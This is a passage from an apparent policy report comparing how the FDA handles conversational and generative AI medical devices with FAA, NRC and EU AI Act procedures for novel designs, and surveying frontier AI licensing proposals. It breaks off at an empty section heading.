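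But with speech, unlike a keypad, the software can misrecord what the patient enters. A patient may correctly say "fifteen" and the software may record "fifty", or a patient may mention feeling shaky in the middle of a long answer and the software may not record it as a symptom. Innolitics considers extracting the wrong facts, or sending them to the wrong place, the most serious risk from the language model. The published summaries don't give an error rate for voice or chat, or the number of participants in the human factors studies.

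People also ask a conversational system questions. Someone who hears a new dose may want to know whether to take it after skipping lunch, and a language model, unlike a keypad app, can produce a fluent answer that is not in the treatment plan. How UpDoc handles such questions matters more for equivalence than how it calculates doses, because unscripted medical advice would raise a different question of safety, and a device that gives it should fail the 510(k) test.

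On the public evidence, the finding is reasonable for a product that collects data and passes on instructions from a fixed program. It would be hard to justify if the language model could advise patients in its own words, and the FDA has not published enough to rule that out. The agency could have settled the matter without a clinical trial by publishing how often the software recorded the wrong value with different accents, in noisy rooms and for patients with low blood sugar, who may be confused when they speak.

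Innolitics traces UpDoc to a randomised Stanford trial of voice-based software for managing insulin, which ran from 2021 to 2022. The trial could support the general approach, but the version patients receive now may work quite differently, and the clearance did not depend on the trial.

Under a De Novo request, the FDA could have used special controls to require every later product to report its error rate for speech and to block advice outside the treatment plan. Instead, UpDoc can now serve as a predicate without those requirements. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to device makers, tells companies that want to avoid De Novo to put a conversational layer around a fixed procedure. A product that let its language model choose the dose would probably fail a comparison with UpDoc, but letting the model answer a few questions about meals would look like a much smaller change.

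## Changing an authorised product, and trading proof for monitoring

The FDA authorises a device based on tests of one version. A contractor locked IDx-DR before its trial, so the sensitivity of 87.2% applies only to that version. But makers regularly fix faults, close security holes, support new cameras and retrain algorithms on more data, and any of these changes could make the product better or worse at finding disease.

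A maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Version 2.3 of IDx-DR, for example, went through 510(k) review in 2022. If a company had to do this every time it retrained an algorithm, the old version's mistakes would continue to affect patients while the FDA reviewed the new one.

### Change control plans

A change control plan lets the FDA review changes to a product before the maker makes them. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

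Suppose the maker of Caption Guidance, the ultrasound software that had the first such plan, wanted to retrain it to give better directions for one view of the heart. The plan would describe the retraining and its limits, the test data, and a pass mark, such as how often users must obtain a picture good enough to interpret. The impact assessment would cover possible side effects, such as worse directions for another view.

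The FDA authorised the first plans in 2020, before Congress gave it express authority to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress granted that authority in December 2022, under a statute that requires the changed device to remain safe and effective and keep its intended use. In guidance on plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA advises makers to list only changes they can test and not to release any that fail.

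The statute also limits one source of predicate drift. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under the plan.

These plans suit a maker that controls its software and knows roughly what it will change. A company that builds on another firm's language model may not know what will change or when. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for its advisers, noted that such products may rely on models that are meant to change "rapidly and often" and that are not medical devices themselves.

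### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. The agency had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by then or shortly before, and none appeared to be generative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Innolitics disagrees because it counts UpDoc as an authorised generative AI device.

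The FDA states on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from makers. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. It contains 26 questions for the public, and rules could be a long way off. Covington notes that the main guidance documents took years to arrive after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

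The FDA suggests judging the risk of a generative AI function on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, rising from giving information that does not push the user towards a decision, to advising a particular action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with no supervision. The other measures how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The examples below come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the fullest published account of the FDA's paper.

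| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

A maker could not lower its product's risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. Software for patients might get a higher rating than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also look at how whole conversations develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with advice to stop taking a drug. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

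The grid would help the FDA decide how much evidence to ask for, but Covington points out that the agency has not explained how positions on it correspond to classes I, II and III. Nor has the agency said which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to generative AI, because nobody can list every question a patient might type. The approach is similar to how medical examiners assess doctors. They test knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases, supervise early practice and check again later.

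The maker would first run the device through benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases that do not involve treating patients. The FDA lists ten things these might measure, including whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its intended purpose when users try to push it outside, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, and performs equally well for people with different accents. A device that can take actions would also have to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The maker would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A foundation model is a general model that other companies adapt for their own products.

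The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to ordinary care. In ascending order of rigour and exposure of patients, the options are:

- running the device on records of real patients;
- running it alongside current care with its outputs hidden, known as shadow deployment;
- having trained actors play patients;
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases;
- carrying out a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

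The FDA says that not every device would need the last of these. A wrong answer can't hurt anyone in shadow deployment, but shadow deployment can't show what a doctor or patient would do with the answer. The main study of Sepsis ImmunoScore couldn't show this either.

The FDA also has to choose what to compare the device with. For many devices it suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. A panel will usually be harder to match than one median doctor. A device as good as the median doctor could help someone who has no doctor but worsen care for someone who has an excellent one.

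Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds that the FDA leaves out the more basic question of how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. A maker should derive its pass marks from these requirements, and Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of test methods. For a device that converses, the maker and the FDA would first have to agree on what a good answer is.

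### Models that the device maker does not control

A device maker that rents a language model may know little about how the developer trained it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the developer can still affect which requests the device refuses, how it formats answers and which version of the model it runs.

The FDA suggests a voluntary master file to fill part of this gap. The model's developer would send the agency confidential material, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and a commitment to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and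 effective (Applied Clinical Trials (2026)).

This arrangement could spare the FDA from reviewing the same model again in every application. It would help device makers less, because they might still not see the information they need to predict the model's failures. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Commercial pressure might give developers a reason to take part, if hospitals or device makers came to prefer models that have a file.

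Updates to the underlying model are harder to deal with. A developer might improve a model for its millions of ordinary users and, without knowing it, change how a medical product built on that model responds to a patient with chest pain. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, such as through contracts and technical controls. A maker could insist on a fixed version of the model and advance notice of its retirement. It could also repeat the original benchmarks whenever the model changed, perhaps under a change control plan. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a test every night to catch unannounced changes. A nightly test would catch a fall in performance on the cases it contains, but could easily miss one on other cases.

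### Less proof before sale

The FDA's most consequential question in the paper is whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance, known as drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

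Innolitics, which sells its services to device makers, argued for this trade to the FDA's advisers in 2024. Its case is that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and the maker must pay for it before earning anything from the product. Monitoring covers the version patients are using now and can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Innolitics also argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway.

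That last argument partly undermines the others. If good makers would monitor their products anyway, the FDA would be giving up evidence before sale in return for monitoring it could mostly have had without the trade. It would gain more from makers that would not otherwise monitor, but it has the most reason to distrust those makers.

The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits against risks already allows data collected after a product goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to agree to this. The De Novo grants that Johnston and colleagues studied suggest a different problem, because the FDA often accepted weak evidence of effectiveness but almost never required a postmarket study to address the uncertainty.

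### When monitoring can replace proof

Monitoring protects patients only if someone can see the failures. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and clinicians review 500 randomly chosen conversations a month. They have a 61% chance of finding no dangerous advice in the first month. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, they would need to review about 3,000 conversations, which would take six months. If patients have 100,000 conversations a month with the device, about 600 conversations will have included dangerous advice by then.

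Noticing a change for the worse takes longer. Reviewers would need about 23,500 conversations from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the error rate had doubled from one in 1,000. An AI reviewer could read them all, which is a good argument for using one, but it will miss the device's mistakes if it is prone to the same ones. The FDA suggests that an AI system judging benchmark answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and the same rule would make sense here.

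The number of people harmed before the maker corrects a fault is roughly the number of uses per month, multiplied by the rate of harm per use and by the number of months the fault lasts. A small launch limits monthly use with little effort, and makes trading proof for monitoring much easier to defend than an immediate release to everyone would.

Monitoring can replace proof only if the harm is also reversible. If software recommends the wrong cream for poison ivy, the rash persists and the patient tries something else. If its advice leads a patient having a heart attack to stay home, the patient may die. Both failures might be equally rare and equally easy to find in the logs, but finding the second does not help that patient. A regulator should want strong evidence before sale for functions that can cause irreversible harm, however good the monitoring is.

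Somebody must then be able to stop the product quickly. This is easier with software than with implants, because a maker can switch software off for every user in a day, whereas women with vaginal mesh still had the mesh after it left the market. Legal action is slower. The FDA can order a recall if a device will probably cause serious harm or death, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not meet that test. Moving a whole device type to class III takes a long time, and more than a decade passed between the FDA's first warnings about surgical mesh and its order to stop selling mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair.

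A better bargain would require the maker to agree before launch on an error rate at which it must suspend the product, and the authorisation would lapse unless the maker produced the promised data by a fixed date. The FDA might need new powers for this. Lenz thinks that the paper's ideas for testing before sale fit existing procedures but that the monitoring ideas may not. Under current quality rules, a design change after release triggers fresh verification, but a generative AI device may drift without any distinct change.

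### The record of postmarket duties

The FDA's experience with monitoring devices after sale gives little reason to rely on such monitoring. Five years after the agency ordered safety studies of mesh, none had reported results. Nearly 30% of reports of harm from devices miss their deadline, according to a study listed in Medtech Insight's *Generative AI Devices The Focus Of First FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee*. That figure covers only reports that were filed, and a missed diagnosis may never lead to one.

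The American Hospital Association, whose members use many of these products, told the FDA that the agency's monitoring of AI devices still has gaps and that some risks may emerge only after deployment (24x7). In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public which performance measures to use and what should trigger a reassessment (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

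The mesh record may be too pessimistic a guide to software. Software can store every input and output, whereas there is no record of how a mesh is performing until a patient complains. Makers could therefore monitor software far better than they monitored implants. But if a device advises a patient to stay at home, its log won't show what happened to the patient that night. Only hospital records might show that, and the maker needs an agreement with hospitals to get them.

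### What clinicians and industry told the FDA

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments by the autumn (Reuter, 2026: *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026: *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

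ATA Action, a telehealth group, also called for manufacturers to be accountable. It supported change control plans and wanted federal and state "sandboxes", supervised settings for trying out products under relaxed rules (Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise rate similar products differently. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default, since some of it only prepares them for a later appointment with a doctor.

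The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency". It would rather have makers test specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising an urgent case, and report where the device fails. A doctor who passes an examination has probably acquired many related skills that the examiners did not test, but that assumption is much less safe for software. Task-by-task results would at least show which skills the maker had checked.

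Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how comparing a device with an average clinician would fit with legal liability for harm, or whether it would reassure patients who doubt the accuracy of AI used in their care. A patient can sue a doctor for a negligent mistake. If a device that performs as well as the median doctor overall makes the same mistake, it is less clear who should be responsible, especially when one company sells the device and another has just updated the model.

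### A pilot that allows use before authorisation

While it collected these comments, the FDA was already trying a version of the trade. Its TEMPO pilot allows selected makers to supply digital health devices to patients before the agency has authorised the devices for that use. The FDA announced the pilot in a December 2025 notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, and began taking statements of interest on 2 January 2026.

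The pilot works through enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA tells a maker it does not intend to enforce certain requirements. The device remains unauthorised. A maker can ask the FDA not to enforce the authorisation requirement, the rules for investigational devices, and even the rules on informed consent and ethics board review. The FDA decides case by case which requests to accept.

The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers for the pilot in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established forms of those diseases; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not present a potential for serious risk. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the pilot covers devices only when makers supply them for care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards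 measurable improvements in patients' health.

A maker must provide data that the device is "adequately safe" and show a reasonable expectation that it could benefit patients. This standard is lower than reasonable assurance, which requires evidence that the device is effective. In return, the maker collects data on patients' results, shares them with the FDA and eventually applies for authorisation. The FDA suggests interim reports, for example every six months, on harms, new risks and progress. Taking part does not guarantee a favourable decision later.

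FDA (2026) named Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July. Dexcom's glucose programme gives patients tailored guidance and "AI insights" and is meant to help screen for diabetes. According to *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, the health news outlet STAT reported in September that generative AI products from Cadence and Limbic had joined. The summary wrongly dates the pilot's launch to that month. The FDA's 2025 notice allows AI devices in general into the pilot but does not mention generative AI.

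The pilot meets some of the conditions for a sound trade. It is small, a clinician is involved, and Medicare can remove organisations that fail its standards for quality, safety or results. However, the notice sets no common deadline for applying and no rate of harm at which a maker must stop. The maker proposes its own timetable and performance goals. The notice also does not require a comparison group, and without one the device could appear more effective than it is, because people often join a programme when their blood sugar or pain is at its worst and many would have improved somewhat anyway.

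Depression is the hardest case for the rule against serious risk. Some depressed patients will mention suicide even to a seemingly harmless program that discusses sleep and exercise, and a poor reply could do harm that reporting it later cannot undo. The FDA could reduce this danger by requiring makers to prove, before any patient uses such a program, that it reliably recognises these conversations and passes them to a person.

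## How other regulators approve designs that no standard covers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, also has to write requirements for designs that its rules do not adequately cover. Before airlines can fly a new model, its maker must obtain a type certificate from the agency by showing that the design meets published standards. Under *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*, if those standards are inadequate because of a "novel or unusual design feature", the agency writes special conditions, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules.

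### Special conditions and equivalent safety

A special condition under the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 11.19* applies to one aircraft design, while a special control written through De Novo covers every later device of the same type. The FAA develops its conditions with the maker's participation, but it also publishes a draft for comment, so competitors and pilots can object before the text is final.

The FAA uses a different procedure, a finding of equivalent safety, when a suitable rule exists but the design does not follow it. The maker has to show that other features make the design as safe as one that follows the rule. For instance, if a rule required a separate warning light, a maker might show that a message on the main display alerts pilots just as well.

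Both procedures rely on a level of safety that regulators have already set. In a large aircraft, a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An engineer therefore has a target even for a component that has never flown. The FDA has no such figure for medical devices.

### The Boeing 787 battery

In September 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The agency's battery rules did not adequately cover the ways these batteries fail. A lithium-ion cell can get so hot that its own chemical reactions heat it further (thermal runaway), and the liquid inside it can burn.

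The FAA responded with nine requirements in its *Special Conditions* (2007). The second stated that the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Others dealt with toxic gases, corrosive leaks and heat from short circuits. Most described an outcome and left Boeing to propose how to achieve and prove it. The condition on charging was more specific, and required a system that controlled the charging rate and could disconnect the battery automatically.

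Boeing predicted that a cell in a 787 battery would vent, meaning release gas or fluid, about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries vented within ten days. The first caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and the second forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing in Japan. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours in total, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing's prediction implied about 0.005 ventings in that time, so the actual rate was nearly 400 times higher than predicted.

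The prediction came from GS Yuasa, which made the batteries. The company had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. That may have been enough data for industrial use. Supporting a rate of one failure in 10 million hours with 95% confidence requires about 30 million hours without a failure. For an eight-cell battery like the 787's, that is 240 million cell-hours, which 14,000 cells in constant use would reach in about two years.

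The companies in effect treated the industrial cell as a predicate, relying on its record without showing that it applied to aircraft. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether the cells would face similar demands and surroundings in a factory and an aircraft.

Boeing also relied on a single test to judge how far a battery failure would spread. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a battery to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside one cell would not set off the others, and in its safety assessment it treated overcharging as the only known cause of a battery fire.

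GS Yuasa had run the nail test once, on a battery that differed from the final design. The battery was cooler than its maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C) and had no electrical grounding, though batteries in the aircraft would be grounded. After the fires, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. Thermal runaway spread in the two grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one. US investigators found that it also spread in an ungrounded battery at the maximum temperature. A few more tests in realistic conditions would probably have exposed the fault before the aircraft carried passengers.

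The second special condition seems to prohibit what happened in Boston, but its wording did not make clear what Boeing had to test. In a letter of safety recommendations, the NTSB reported that Boeing and the FAA had both testified that they thought the condition applied only to failures that produced smoke and fire. Since they believed that a short circuit could not cause a fire, none of the formal qualification tests forced a cell into thermal runaway. The regulation for retinal software has the opposite weakness, because it lists the tests a maker must run but does not set a passing score.

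The NTSB blamed the fire on an internal short circuit, on Boeing's failure to design for its worst effects and on the FAA's failure to notice. The reviewers who missed the problem included Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA. French investigators agreed that a short circuit had started the fire, but objected that nobody had established what caused the short circuit.

The FAA grounded US 787s on the day of the second incident and did not let them fly again until Boeing had changed the battery. The new version had better insulation between cells, a steel enclosure meant to contain the damage if a cell failed again, and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The NTSB recommended a compulsory test in which the maker forces one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and in the worst conditions it could face.

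One battery is too little evidence to condemn special conditions in general. The 787 had special conditions on 13 other subjects, and investigators looked closely at the battery only because it caught fire. But the case shows that a well-chosen requirement can fail if the maker's evidence rests on an assumption that no reviewer challenges.

### The 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending the 737's type certificate, which dates from the 1960s. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft generally has to apply current standards to whatever the change affects, but other parts can remain under older rules. Keeping the older rules is sensible for a door or a seat that has worked well for decades.

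The 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing treated MCAS as an extension of an existing control function and did not explain it in the pilots' manuals. The software relied on one sensor at a time. After false readings from that sensor, it repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

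In predicate drift, small losses add up over many comparisons, whereas the MAX's resemblance to older 737s made a single dangerous change look minor. The FAA could have written a special condition for MCAS, but only if someone had first recognised that the software was new and important enough to need one.

### Reactors unlike the ones in the rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Many advanced designs "do not fit neatly into this framework", as the law firm Orrick puts it in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Some are cooled by liquid sodium, molten salt or helium, so a rule about emergency cooling water may be meaningless for them.

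The NRC can exempt an applicant from a rule that does not fit. The exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national security. It also requires special circumstances, such as when applying the rule is not necessary to achieve its purpose. Even conventional plants have needed exemptions. The NRC's rule on emergency cooling named two materials for the tubes that hold nuclear fuel, so operators had to ask for exemptions before using newer alloys.

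An exemption removes an unsuitable requirement without replacing it. Sodium coolant, for example, reacts violently with water, and there was little reason to address that hazard in rules for water-cooled reactors. Under Part 50, the designer of a sodium-cooled reactor has to propose its main design criteria, using those for water-cooled plants as a guide, and the NRC decides whether they are adequate. This resembles a De Novo request, in which the maker proposes the special controls. However, the NRC's approval of one applicant's criteria does not make them a regulation for all similar reactors.

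In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that could apply to any reactor technology. The resulting rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's final rule. It came more than a year before the legal deadline (Nuclear News, in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026)). Part 53 is optional, so developers can still apply under Parts 50 and 52. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as part of a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations that the president ordered.

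Part 53 is less prescriptive than the older rules and gives designers more freedom if their risk analyses support it. A rule of this kind might limit the radiation dose that people nearby could receive after an accident, rather than specify a cooling system. The designer could meet the limit with water cooling, sodium cooling or a reactor that shuts itself down.

In return, the regulator has to rely more on the designer's estimates of what could go wrong and how often. Such estimates can be wrong even when they are part of a formal risk analysis, as Boeing's was for the 787 battery, and a new type of reactor may have even less operating history to draw on. The NRC can partly compensate by requiring wider safety margins or tests on a prototype. It has also proposed to let applicants rely on earlier design authorisations and testing by the US energy and defence departments, according to Hogan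 Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. This is closer to clearance by comparison, and its value would depend on how thoroughly those departments had tested the design and how closely the commercial reactor matched it.

### Missing standards under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The law states these requirements broadly. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which the Act does not quantify.

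Harmonised standards are meant to provide the detail. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If a company follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The company can choose another method, but then has to prove compliance without that presumption.

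The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and a Council of the EU document gives the new deadline as August 2026. To speed up the work, they decided that a draft could skip its final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies might therefore have to follow a standard with known faults or give up the presumption.

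By October 2026 only one standard was ready, and the rest were still in development (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, regularly updated). That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which is how a company organises and checks its own work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A maker of hiring software could use it to set up its procedures but would still have to decide how accurate the software must be. The standard's presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference (Digital Policy Alert).

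Article 41 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards organisations refuse a request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. It may do so only if no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable period. Following the specifications also gives a presumption of conformity, and a company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must withdraw them once a harmonised standard covers the same ground.

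The missed deadlines appeared to meet one of the conditions for using this power, but the EU postponed the requirements instead. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026 for uses that the AI Act lists directly, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The reasons given in the regulation are late standards, late common specifications and delays in setting up national authorities. These dates are in force as of December 2026.

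The Commission's original proposal would have let it bring the rules into force early if it found that standards, common specifications or guidance were adequate. Companies in the listed areas would then have had six months to comply (CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*). The final law instead sets fixed dates, which makes planning easier and prevents a slow committee from delaying the rules indefinitely. However, the rules will start on those dates even if the standards are unfinished, unless legislators postpone them again.

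There is a good argument for the delay, since a small company can't easily prove that its system has an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and authorities in different countries might interpret the phrase differently. But people affected by high-risk systems must wait an extra 16 months for the rules to protect them in the listed uses, and an extra year for AI in regulated products. The EU could have narrowed the gap by issuing common specifications for a few of the most important risks.

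The AI Act requires closer scrutiny of one group of products when no standard exists. The maker of a remote biometric identification system can do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards. If neither standards nor common specifications exist, an independent body must assess the system. Makers of most other listed systems, including hiring software, assess their own products whether or not a standard exists.

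### Who writes the requirement, and who inherits it

The table compares the requirements that these procedures produce with those of a De Novo order.

| Procedure | Who writes the requirement | Outcome or method | Is it public? | Do later products inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Novo special controls | FDA, starting from the maker's proposals | Mostly types of test and labelling, with few pass marks | Yes, after the grant | Yes, every device of that type |
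| Aviation special conditions | FAA, with the maker's participation | Mostly outcomes | Yes, in draft and final form | Normally only later versions of the same aircraft with the same feature |
| Nuclear design criteria under Part 50 | The designer, subject to NRC approval | Mostly what the safety systems must achieve | Mostly, except for confidential details | No, though others can propose similar ones |
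| Nuclear rules under Part 53 | NRC | Mostly outcomes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who chooses this route |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, with a Commission check | Methods for meeting the law's broad requirements | The reference is free, but standards bodies usually sell the text | Yes, any company can use them |

Other regulators, then, also write requirements around new products. De Novo is unusual because one company's application both produces rules for a whole type of product and lets competitors use that company's product as a predicate.

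The EU differs most from the others in allowing sales while requirements are missing. A novel medical device stays off the US market until the FDA acts, a new aircraft can't carry passengers without a type certificate, and a reactor can't operate without a licence. In each case, the company has a strong reason to help the regulator finish the requirements. High-risk AI systems can remain on sale in Europe during the postponement, subject to other laws, so their makers lose little if the standards are late. Some may gain, because a system already on the market when the rules begin can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. The US made a similar concession in 1976 to medical devices already on sale, but it also let makers of new devices use the older ones as predicates, which the EU does not allow for AI systems.

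Private drafting also makes it harder for outsiders to see who shaped a requirement. Companies subject to the law can have experts on the CEN and CENELEC committees that draft standards. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to give access to the finished texts of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is about how the standards organisations write them.

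De Novo requests now take less than a year on average, and the alternatives have all taken longer. The 787's battery conditions took effect about three years after Boeing first raised the subject, the first EU standard took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request, and Part 53 took seven years from the law that ordered it. The comparison makes De Novo look better than it is, because a rule for all reactors is a much bigger job than one for a single type of software. Still, a regulator of a fast-moving technology may have to accept narrower rules to get them in time.

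Writing conditions for one design at a time also makes mistakes easier to correct. After the 787 fires, the FAA told the NTSB that it would set out acceptable tests for each new applicant while a committee revised the industry's battery standard. It was also checking earlier approvals for batteries that needed more testing. FDA reviewers can ask the next maker of a device for better data, but the agency can change the special controls only by amending a regulation that applies to every company selling that type of device.

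## What frontier AI licensing proposals and current rules require

As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Several bills in Congress would change that, but they would give the government different powers. A licensing requirement keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it. A power to block lets the developer release the model unless the regulator objects, so the release goes ahead if the regulator is too slow to act. An audit checks whether a company follows rules, which the company may have written itself. A disclosure requirement only makes the company publish or report information.

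### Proposals for approval before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for frontier models. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) developed the idea into a scheme for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. De Novo requires no approval before training. IDx could train its retinal software without asking the FDA, because an untested program on a company's own computers endangers no patients. A very capable model, however, might do damage before anyone buys it.

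Salvador lists five obstacles to such a scheme. One is the difficulty of setting a standard for what a model must show to be ready for deployment. The others are developers who deploy without approval, unreliable experiments on models, the need to filter out safe models early, and the cost of the process.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill under which independent auditors would certify an AI system's safeguards. A new federal office would review the audits and decide whether to issue a permit, and it could demand more safeguards first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has also recommended licences, with the developer bearing the burden of proof. Its draft *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys an advanced system, and would ban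 the most dangerous systems. "Uses" would apparently cover models that a company keeps for its own staff.

Some of these ideas come from medicine. Mark and Scher (2025) cite the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) in *Governing AI R&D*, where they argue for approval regulation. They point to the FDA's staged process for drugs, which runs from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. They think involving the regulator at every stage would make unexpected risks after approval less likely.

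*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) addresses the missing standard more directly by proposing that federal science, health and security agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have only six months to publish them. Biosafety levels rest on what scientists have learned about particular microbes, whereas AI models can gain new abilities with each release.

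### What the White House did in 2026

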